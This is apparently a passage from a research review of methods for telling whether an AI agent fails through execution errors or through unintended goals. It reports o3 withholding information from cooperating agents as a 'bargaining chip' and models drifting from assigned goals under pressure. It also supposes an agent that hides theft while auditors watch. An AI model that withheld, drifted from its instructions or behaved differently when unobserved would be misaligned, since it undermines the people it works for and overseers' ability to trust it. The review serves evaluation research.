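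Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether stated preferences affect what a model does. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted utilities that predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing. Then they asked the models to write competition entries, including essays, grant proposals and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low, and other models judged the entries without knowing which was which.

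The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the models' own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. The models could have written better, since entries written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it. What the sponsor would fund could also affect their writing. When it was something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

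Preferences can show up in choices as well as in effort. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the models had to do the tasks they picked. They chose the shorter version of tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of creative work. This is a pattern in what the models did, although their choices only affected which text they would write next.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about their priorities with their moves in games where players' choices affect one another. Stated preferences were again a poor guide, since the answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than the moves did. The analysis estimates a model's preferences separately from its imperfect decision-making, so a bad move need not count as evidence of a different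 goal. Predictions improved when they included both.

Asking a model to explain its choices doesn't solve the problem. In Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), language models chose between options with four attributes, such as a drug's safety and effectiveness. A simple statistical model of past choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the choices were systematic. But the attribute the language model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time.

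All this weakens the case for inferring a model's goals from its answers to a questionnaire. A model whose stated ranking puts AI above human well-being may never act on that ranking, and inconsistent answers about ladders and countries do not show that the same model will have incoherent goals when it works as an agent. Evidence about agents' goals has to come mainly from what they do when their actions have effects.

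### One goal that calls for different choices

An agent can act differently in different contexts while keeping the same goal. A taxi driver who always wants the fastest route will take the motorway at noon and the back streets at rush hour. A model whose goal is to write what the reader expects might likewise choose differently in a news article and a vlog. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments do not distinguish a shift in preferences from a shift in the model's guess about what the user expects.

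This reply is sometimes right, but it can explain away any inconsistency unless it comes with predictions. Someone who proposes a fixed goal should be able to say in advance what the agent will do in a new context, without adding a condition each time a prediction fails. The agent's choices should also change when the proposed reason for their differences is removed. If a model chooses differently because it is writing for different readers, then convincing it that nobody will read either text should make its choices in the news article and the vlog more alike.

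The same approach can distinguish the switching agent from one that always aims to hide money but behaves well while auditors are watching. If both became convinced that the auditors had left for good, the agent with the hidden goal would start stealing in ordinary tasks, but the switching agent would still pay ordinary bills correctly.

Separating the two explanations therefore requires knowing what the agent believes as well as what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to do this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. From these answers they worked out how heavily the model weighted each kind of mistake.

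Suppose a model must either diagnose an illness or rule it out, and treats missing the illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. It should diagnose the illness whenever it estimates the probability at above 20%. If new test results raise its estimate from 10% to 30%, its decision will change but its goal will not. If its estimate stays at 30% and it stops diagnosing the illness, its weighting of the two mistakes must have changed, or it has made an error.

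When Yamin and colleagues gave models the correct probability of illness, a change meant to affect only beliefs, the models' preferences changed too. The improvement predicted from the models' original costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. With costs estimated again from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75, though these costs had the advantage of coming from the decisions they were used to explain. Models became less willing to defer when the prompt included a number. Better information alone doesn't explain that, so it is evidence against a fixed goal, at least in these tasks.

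Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B that predicted which tasks it would choose. When the model chose between two tasks, they could move the chance that it picked the first from about 1% to 99% by strengthening the pattern for that task and weakening it for the other, so the pattern helps to cause the choice. In the model's usual assistant role, the pattern was stronger for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When they told the model to play an evil character, the order reversed.

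If one fixed set of preferences lay behind every role, the roles might have shown something in common. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The model partly shared its internal machinery for rating tasks across roles, but favoured different things in different roles. However, an explicit instruction to be evil is a much bigger change than a switch from news to vlogs, and nobody can yet rule out that the model was pursuing a more general goal of playing whatever part the prompt assigns. An internal rating may also change because an option has become more useful for some further goal. To settle this, researchers would have to track internal ratings, beliefs and actions together while changing the context and keeping the usefulness of each option the same.

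## Why watching behaviour may not show which limit is at work

Suppose a company's payments agent sends money to the wrong account one time in five. It may be making mistakes while pursuing a harmless goal, or it may sometimes adopt a harmful goal and pursue it well. The record of individual payments can look the same in both cases, but more reliable execution would fix only the mistakes.

Economists and psychologists have long had this problem when studying people. *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2014) reproduces a 1951 result from Mosteller and Nogee, who offered one person the same bets 14 times each. Every bet had a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and otherwise paid a prize. The person always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, the person sometimes accepted and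 sometimes refused the same bet.

### Three models of inconsistent choice

Economists mainly use three models for such behaviour. In each, an agent chooses between options x and y, U(x) is the value it places on x, and P(x) is the probability that it picks x.

In the tremble model, the agent has a fixed preference and a constant chance e of slipping:

$$P(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - e & \text{if } U(x) > U(y) \\ e & \text{if } U(x) < U(y) \end{cases}$$

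This model fits someone who prefers tea to coffee but presses the wrong button on the machine one time in twenty. The chance of a slip is the same however strongly they prefer tea.

In the Fechner model, named after a nineteenth-century psychologist, the values are fixed but the comparison between them is noisy:

$$P(x) = \Pr\big(U(x) - U(y) + \varepsilon > 0\big)$$

Here ε is a random error that averages zero and takes a new value for each choice. The model suits someone judging which of two parcels is heavier by lifting them. They will often be wrong when the weights are close and almost never when one parcel weighs twice as much.

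In the random-preference model, the agent draws a preference afresh and then follows it exactly:

$$P(x) = \sum_k q_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[U_k(x) > U_k(y)\big]$$

The agent takes up preference k with probability q, and the bracketed term is 1 if that preference favours x and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the preferences that favour x. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) gives the example of a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to speak as a committed republican or socialist. Every speech fits one set of views, but most people would still call the politician inconsistent.

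The tremble and Fechner models attribute variation in an agent's choices to its execution, while the random-preference model attributes it to the agent's goals. A win rate for a single pair of options is not enough to distinguish them. For example, the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' answers can describe a model that has fixed values but compares options noisily. It can equally well describe a model that draws new values for both options each time and then follows them perfectly.

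Choices between two options are more informative when one is obviously better in every respect, as Bhatia and Loomes (2017) point out in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*. People sometimes pick the worse option, which they would never do if only their preferences varied, but they pick it far less often than they would if only their comparisons were noisy. Models that allow for both kinds of noise fit the data best.

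When an agent's preferences vary and noise also affects its choices, the option it chooses most often can differ from the one it usually prefers. Bhatia and Loomes simulate a person choosing between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's attitude to risk varies, and 60% of the time it favours the sure $5. Yet the person takes the gamble in 53% of choices. This happens because noise often changes the decision in cautious moments, when the two options seem nearly equal, but rarely in risk-seeking moments, when the gamble seems much better.

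### Two linked choices

Watching an agent make several choices that depend on the same goal can show which limit is at work, even when single choices cannot. Suppose two payments agents each pick the harmful option 20% of the time. The first, a careless agent, always has the goal of paying the bills, unlike the clumsy agent, whose goal was always harmful. The careless agent has a 20% chance of slipping at each choice, independently of its other choices. The second, the switching agent, never slips, but a fifth of its tasks carry the tax-planning label that triggers its harmful goal, and the tester has not noticed the pattern.

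Now suppose that every episode has two choices a thief would need to get right: which account to pay, and which account to write in the log. The careless agent gets both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

| Harmful choices in an episode | Careless agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 20% |
| Exactly one | 32% | 0% |
| Neither | 64% | 80% |

Over 100 episodes, a tester would expect both choices to be harmful in four episodes with the careless agent and twenty with the switching agent. If each episode had a third linked choice, all three would be harmful in 0.8% of the careless agent's episodes and 20% of the switching agent's. With two choices, halving the careless agent's slip rate would cut the share of episodes in which both are harmful from 4% to 1%. The same change would not help with the switching agent, because its harmful choices are not slips.

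### True-and-error models

A real agent may both make execution errors and change its goal. Psychologists use true-and-error models to estimate how much each occurs. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, explain that the experimenter must present each choice to a person at least twice in the same session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that the person's true preference may change between sessions but not within one, so if the two answers differ, one of them must be an error.

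For an AI agent, an episode can take the place of a session. Let h be the share of episodes in which the agent has the harmful goal and e its chance of slipping at each choice. Then:

$$P(\text{both harmful}) = h(1-e)^2 + (1-h)e^2$$

$$P(\text{exactly one harmful}) = 2e(1-e)$$

An agent with the harmful goal makes two harmful choices if it never slips, and an agent with the harmless goal makes two if it slips twice. A single slip by either agent produces a mixed episode, with one harmful choice and one harmless one.

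Suppose a third agent makes two harmful choices in 11% of episodes, exactly one in 18% and none in 71%. It still picks the harmful option 20% of the time. The mixed episodes imply that e is 10%, and the first formula then gives an h of 12.5%. Of every 20 harmful choices, about 11 come from a harmful goal and about 9 are slips.

The two unknowns can fit nearly any values of these three shares, so a good fit doesn't show that the calculation's assumptions are right. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca therefore present two different choice problems twice each, which gives 16 possible patterns of answers. Their most general model has only seven quantities to estimate. If its predictions for the 16 patterns are badly wrong, at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

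### Slips that are not independent

The comparison of 4% with 20% works only if the careless agent's slips are independent. Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) faced a possible lack of independence in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, where people planned a choice and then made it almost immediately. Some may have repeated their plan just to be consistent, so the researchers added a probability of repetition to their true-and-error model.

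An AI agent could do the same, because its first choice is still in its context when it makes the second. If the careless agent copies its first choice with probability r, and otherwise chooses afresh, both choices go wrong with probability 0.2 × (r + 0.2(1 − r)). That is 4% when it never copies, 12% when it copies half the time, and 20% when it always copies. If it always copies, it never has a mixed episode, and its figures are identical to the switching agent's.

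A shared cause would have the same effect as copying. For example, an agent that misreads a supplier's name at the start may get both the payment and the log entry wrong. Lee's finding that one unusual tool call made another more likely also suggests that agents' errors can cluster. A tester who assumes that errors are independent will then mistake some of them for signs of harmful goals.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because goal drift within an episode could look like unreliable execution. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* (Birnbaum and Quan, 2020) simulated a similar problem in people, whose true preferences could change during a session. The true-and-error model counted these changes as errors, so it overestimated the error rate. Its estimates of how common each preference was remained surprisingly accurate, and tests of fit revealed that an assumption had failed. But each simulated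 data set had 10,000 sessions, and such tests can miss the problem in small samples.

Researchers have disagreed about how often people's answers are independent. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca report that people agree with their own earlier answers more often than they would if the answers were independent, especially when little time has passed between answers, as one would expect if preferences change slowly. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected to the earlier analyses behind this view, arguing that the tests had unknown false-positive rates and that the results did not replicate within the same participant.

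AI agents are easier to test repeatedly than people. Loomes and Pogrebna calculated that an ideal version of their experiment could need 600 to 800 questions per person, but they asked at most 200 because a longer session would have been too tedious to produce good data. An AI agent doesn't get bored, and a tester can start each episode with no memory of the last one. This stops the agent from copying its choices from earlier episodes, but it can still copy an earlier choice within the same episode. Deleting the first choice from the context before the agent makes the second would prevent this, but might also delete whatever had set the agent's goal.

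### Slips and varying preferences in people

*A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compares the three models directly, using data from two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of risky options. It combines the models in various ways with two theories of how people value a bet. In expected utility theory, people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. In rank-dependent theory, the weight also depends on how good the outcome is compared with the others.

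The best-fitting model combined rank-dependent theory with random preferences and a tremble, or occasional slip. People slipped less often as they gained experience, but a model with varying preferences still fitted their choices best. This is a human example of execution improving without goals becoming fixed. It is only a partial example because their choices also moved closer to expected utility theory, so practice seems to have made them more consistent in that way too.

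Newer work shows how much conclusions about whether preferences are stable depend on linking each person's answers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people have the same attitude to risk when they choose between bets as when they state what a bet is worth to them. Earlier studies compared the share of people who favoured the safer option under each method and treated any difference as a sign of unstable preferences. The paper shows that stable preferences with noisy answers can produce such a difference.

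In 424 experiments that recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that group shares clearly conflicted with stable preferences only 12% of the time, even under their strongest assumptions about noise. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and assumed that noise and differences between people follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of the 84 groups into which they had sorted the data. Linking the data made the test much more powerful, but they caution that a rejection may mean only that an assumption about noise is wrong.

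### Any behaviour fits any goal

Better data can help a tester estimate slips if the tester first assumes what slips look like. Without such an assumption, no amount of observed behaviour is enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the core of the proof applies to any agent.

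The argument starts with an observer who already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, so watching it for longer would teach the observer nothing. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A split fits if applying the planner to the reward produces the policy.

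Any reward is compatible with an agent's policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and carries out that policy anyway. The table gives four ways to split the policy of an agent that pays every bill correctly into a planner and a reward.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Points for paying bills | Picks the actions that earn the most points |
| Points for leaving bills unpaid | Picks the actions that earn the fewest points |
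| No points for anything | Carries out a fixed list of actions |
| One point for whatever the agent in fact does | Takes the action that scores highest at that moment |

The extreme case is the planner that minimises its reward. On this account, the agent wants to leave the bills unpaid and is so bad at it that it pays them all. Write π for the policy, R for the reward and p for the planner, so that p(R) = π. Define the opposite planner, −p, as one that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. Then:

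$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The opposite planner with the opposite reward therefore produces exactly the same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible split. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no split that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two splits in the table consist of little more than the policy and a few short instructions, so they are always among the simplest. The opposite split adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about equally simple.

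The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible split had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture may not hold for an AI agent with simpler habits, but even then the sensible account would be no simpler than its opposite.

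The four splits all match what the agent does now, but they imply different behaviour if someone improves its planner. An agent that wants to pay bills will keep paying them. An agent that wants to leave them unpaid, and pays only because its planner always picks the worst way to achieve its goal, will stop paying.

True-and-error models have the same ambiguity on a small scale. Their formulas give identical results if you replace h with 1 − h and e with 1 − e. The third agent could therefore have a harmful goal in 12.5% of episodes and slip 10% of the time, or have one in 87.5% of episodes and slip 90% of the time. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca exclude the second reading by assuming that nobody errs more than half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid similarly argue against regarding very frequent trembles as mistakes, since they find no reason to do so.

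### Narrowing the choice

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They don't conclude that goals are unknowable, and they hope that a few normative assumptions, with enough data, would settle the rest.

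It is plausible to assume that an AI agent that plans well in general does not become perfectly self-defeating in one area. An agent that can find a supplier's account number, stay under the daily limit and correct a rejected transfer is unlikely to be trying to leave the bill unpaid. Defining a goal as an outcome that an agent's choices tend to bring about also excludes any goal that the agent always defeats. But a wrong assumption about how an agent plans can lead an observer to attribute the wrong goal to it with great confidence.

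A tester can narrow the possible explanations further by intervening, for example by changing a task's difficulty and seeing whether the agent's choices change, provided the tester can assume which part of the agent the intervention affects.

Researchers can also measure how long an agent takes to choose. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses this pattern to estimate preferences. Its model was fitted to 100 choices from each person and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times gave better predictions than using choices alone. But response times are also behaviour, and inferring preferences from them requires assuming that hesitation means the options are almost equally preferred.

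Evidence from inside a language model is more direct than evidence from its behaviour. Gilg and colleagues changed which task a model chose by strengthening one pattern of activity and weakening another. If a model had a planner that minimised its reward, researchers might find a pattern that rated bad outcomes highly and a later step that reversed the rating. They would still have to assume that the pattern belongs to the reward and not to the planner. That assumption would be easier to defend if the same pattern predicted the model's choices across tasks that require very different plans.

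## Experiments that separate failing at a goal from not pursuing it

Watching an agent is not enough to tell mistakes from unintended goals, so researchers usually remove the need for one skill, or measure that skill separately, and see whether the failure remains.

Suppose the owner of the payments agent, which sends money to the wrong account one time in five, installs software that fills in the account number once the agent has named the supplier. If the wrong payments stop, the agent had been mistyping account numbers. If the agent now names the wrong supplier one time in five, the errors have another cause, which may still be a lack of skill, such as misreading invoices. Each experiment of this kind tests only one skill, so a researcher who overlooks a skill that the agent lacks may wrongly conclude that the agent was not trying.

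### Sharing information at no cost

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used this method to find out why AI agents fail to help one another. In each run, ten agents built on the same model worked together for 20 rounds. Between them they held 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. In its turn, an agent could ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, all without limit. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

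The best strategy is for an agent to ask for everything it needs, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling.

They then repeated the runs with part of the work automated. With automated requests, software asked for every missing piece each round, and the agents decided whether to answer. With automated answers, software truthfully answered every request, and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit. The table shows finished tasks as a share of the ceiling for four of the eight models.

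| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |

Yadav and colleagues interpret a low score with automated requests as a failure to cooperate, and a low score with automated answers as a lack of competence. On this reading, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini are competent but withhold information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shares information but is bad at asking for it. Claude Sonnet 4 does fairly well at both.

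The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is convincing evidence that its weak point was asking questions. Its score nearly tripled when software asked the questions in its place and fell slightly when software answered them instead.

Fairly good evidence also indicates that o3 withheld information. It answered only about 60% of requests, with or without automation. Each agent wrote private notes before acting, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding or bargaining. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues added a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earned, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100.

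Even so, o3 may still have had the goal in its instructions. An agent might bargain because it wrongly believes that bargaining will raise the group's revenue. The bonus for sending also raised the share of requests that o3 answered only from 60% to 69%, but raised the share of ready tasks that it submitted from 45% to 77%. Such a bonus gives an agent no direct reason to submit more of its own finished work, so greater willingness to share doesn't explain the whole improvement.

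### Whether o3-mini was withholding

The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. At baseline it answered 94.6% of requests, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. (An appendix gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs, so the exact rate is uncertain.) Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when software made the requests instead. If withholding had been its only problem, that change should not have lowered its score.

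When requests were automatic, the share of requests that o3-mini answered fell to 76.5%, and the share of ready tasks that it submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. The drop in submissions looks like poor execution, because submitting a ready task brings in revenue for both the agent and the group, so neither a selfish agent nor a cooperative one has a reason to put it off.

Unanswered requests also hurt performance, because a task needs all four of its pieces. If each request independently has a 94.6% chance of being answered, an agent gets all four pieces in one round of asking 80% of the time. If the chance is 76.5%, that falls to 34%. Agents could still receive the missing pieces in later rounds, so the real effect was smaller.

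But an agent can fail to answer without deciding to withhold. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained phrases about withholding or bargaining, though the runs that supplied them went badly, averaging 27 finished tasks. Perhaps the automatic requests produced more messages than o3-mini could handle, or it lost track of what it was waiting for because it had not written the requests itself. It could also have described withholding in words that the keyword search missed.

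The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because automation changed more than one thing at once. Automating the answers removes both the opportunity to withhold them and the work of answering. When the requests are automated, agents still have to answer and submit. A better experiment would use software to request and submit, leaving agents only to answer, and would vary how many requests each agent received. If o3-mini answered nearly every request when there were few and missed more as the number grew, it would probably be overloaded rather than unwilling.

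### Predicting performance from separate skills

Everitt and colleagues, who define goal-directedness relative to what an agent is able to do, measured each skill separately instead of automating it. They then compared the agent's performance on a larger task with the performance that its skills should allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{predicted} - \text{random}}$$

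A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its skills allow, and 0 means it did no better than an agent choosing at random.

In one task, the agent had to build the tallest tower it could from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were typically off by 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the agent could estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that makes errors like these but always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. For example, if random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated agent reaches 18 cm, and the real agent reaches 17 cm, then the real agent's goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67.

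All eight models tested, the newest from early 2025, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't, and built a worse tower than it could have. Most models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower when told what to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower.

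Everitt and colleagues tested whether the length of the context, which can make models perform worse, explained the shortfall. They led Google's Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time, without clearing the context, and then asked for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length was not the main problem. Their written reasoning also showed that they nearly always understood how to approach the task.

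Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Neither message contained any information about building towers, which suggests that part of the shortfall was a lack of effort. But even with encouragement, the model did not reach the predicted level.

The weakness of this method is that it counts any shortfall not predicted by the separate tests as low goal-directedness. Deciding how accurate an estimate needs to be is also a skill, and an agent needs it more when it has several blocks to compare and a tower to build. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be balancing the assigned goal against a goal of finishing soon. Such an agent fits neither limit neatly, because it pursues the assigned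 goal with less than its full ability.

### Reading a model's map of its surroundings

An agent can also go wrong because it has a false belief about its situation, which is hard to detect from its actions. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a marked square, and looked for such beliefs in the model's internal activity. Researchers can inspect this activity because OpenAI has released the model's weights.

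They trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether each square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

Arghal and colleagues then treated the probe's output as the model's map and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model was often still heading for the goal but relying on an inaccurate map. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that it had stopped heading for the goal.

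Chance probably accounts for some of these matches. In an open area, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid can easily be right on a slightly different one. The decoded map explained 88.4% of wrong moves in fairly open grids but only 37.4% in the densest mazes. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probe seems to recover only an imprecise version of the model's information about the grid.

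A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the decoded map, Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying it into a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, which comes close to giving the model a different grid. The experiment therefore did not establish that the map causes the moves.

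Still, probes could help explain why, in grids with a key that opened nothing, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If the probe showed the goal at the key's location during those moves, the model was probably mistaken about where the goal was, whereas a competing goal would be more plausible if the probe showed the goal in the right place.

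### Goal drift under pressure

Goal drift is the hardest failure to classify, because the agent starts by pursuing its assigned goal and later departs from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions at the start of the context, assigned one goal, either maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. Each available stock served only one of these goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles with arguments for the opposite goal, but no instruction to switch.

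The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted further than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A more forceful prompt calling profit the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in all four models. The models were evidently able to buy profitable stocks, so a lack of ability does not explain their drift.

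In a second experiment, the agents had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to minimise emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they should have avoided.

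Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drift because the instructions are too far back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the models drifted much less, which suggests that distance alone doesn't explain the drift. In another test, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with a nonsense sentence. The more nonsense the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Models that did worse in this test also tended to drift more in the original experiment, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

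### Drift taken over from another agent

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a forceful prompt and profit as the goal, all the newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not.

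They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them take over from there. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued to drift. Models with reasoning did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the models continued the same run, so a different one might have affected them more or less.

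Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents were assigned the goal of putting insured patients first but were pressured to treat the most severely ill first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. Menon and colleagues think this task was easier because the agent only had to sort a queue, though the models may also have had different leanings about whom to treat first.

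### Lost instruction or changed goal

Drift could be a failure of execution, in which the instruction is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does. It could also be a change of goal, which would be unsurprising because context changes models' stated preferences about outcomes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that checks other agents' answers may reject answers that already meet the requirements, because it has come to treat strictness as the aim.

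In the experiment that combined switching with pressure, Arike and colleagues ended each run by asking the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with the assigned one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini's answers are consistent with its goal having changed, but an agent can also answer the question by inferring a goal from its recent trades.

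After taking over from GPT-4o mini, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the assigned goal but struggled to act on it. In a test with a long temporary phase, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. This looks more like poor execution or a misunderstanding than a failure to pursue the goal. GPT-5-mini, for instance, kept fully to its goal only when its instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

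The strongest sign of a changed goal appeared when Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt with its opposite after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on with the old goal. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly and hardly ever mixed them, whereas frequent slips would have produced more mixing. But the agents that kept the old goal may not have noticed the change at the top of the context.

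### Restating the goal just before a decision

A more direct test would be to let an agent drift and then repeat its original instruction right before its next decision. The table shows what each result would suggest.

| After the reminder, the agent ... | This suggests that ... | It does not show whether ... |
|---|---|---|
| returns to the assigned goal and keeps to it | the instruction had stopped affecting its choices, and it is still able to follow it | the reminder revived the old goal or gave the agent a new one |
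| returns to it, but drifts again later | something in the context keeps working against the instruction | the agent is copying its earlier actions or has taken up a goal from them |
| continues as before | a forgotten instruction is not the whole explanation | it has a different goal, misreads the instruction or is copying its earlier actions |

Recovery after a reminder is hard to interpret because some models follow whatever goal they received last. When Menon and colleagues put a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. Recovery in such models would not show that the original goal had survived. A tester should therefore also remind some drifting agents of a goal they never had. If they adopt it as readily as other agents return to their original goal, the reminder is giving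 agents a goal rather than reviving one. Other drifting agents should get an irrelevant message of the same length, to test whether any interruption helps.

A reminder can also strengthen an instruction beyond restoring one that was forgotten. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models formatting rules, such as ending with an exact phrase. The models followed the rules 86% to 89% of the time, but compliance fell as low as 67% when they were given other work as well. Marking the rule as important and repeating the request at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%, usually higher than without the extra work. Mittal made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown, and following a formatting rule is much simpler than pursuing a goal.

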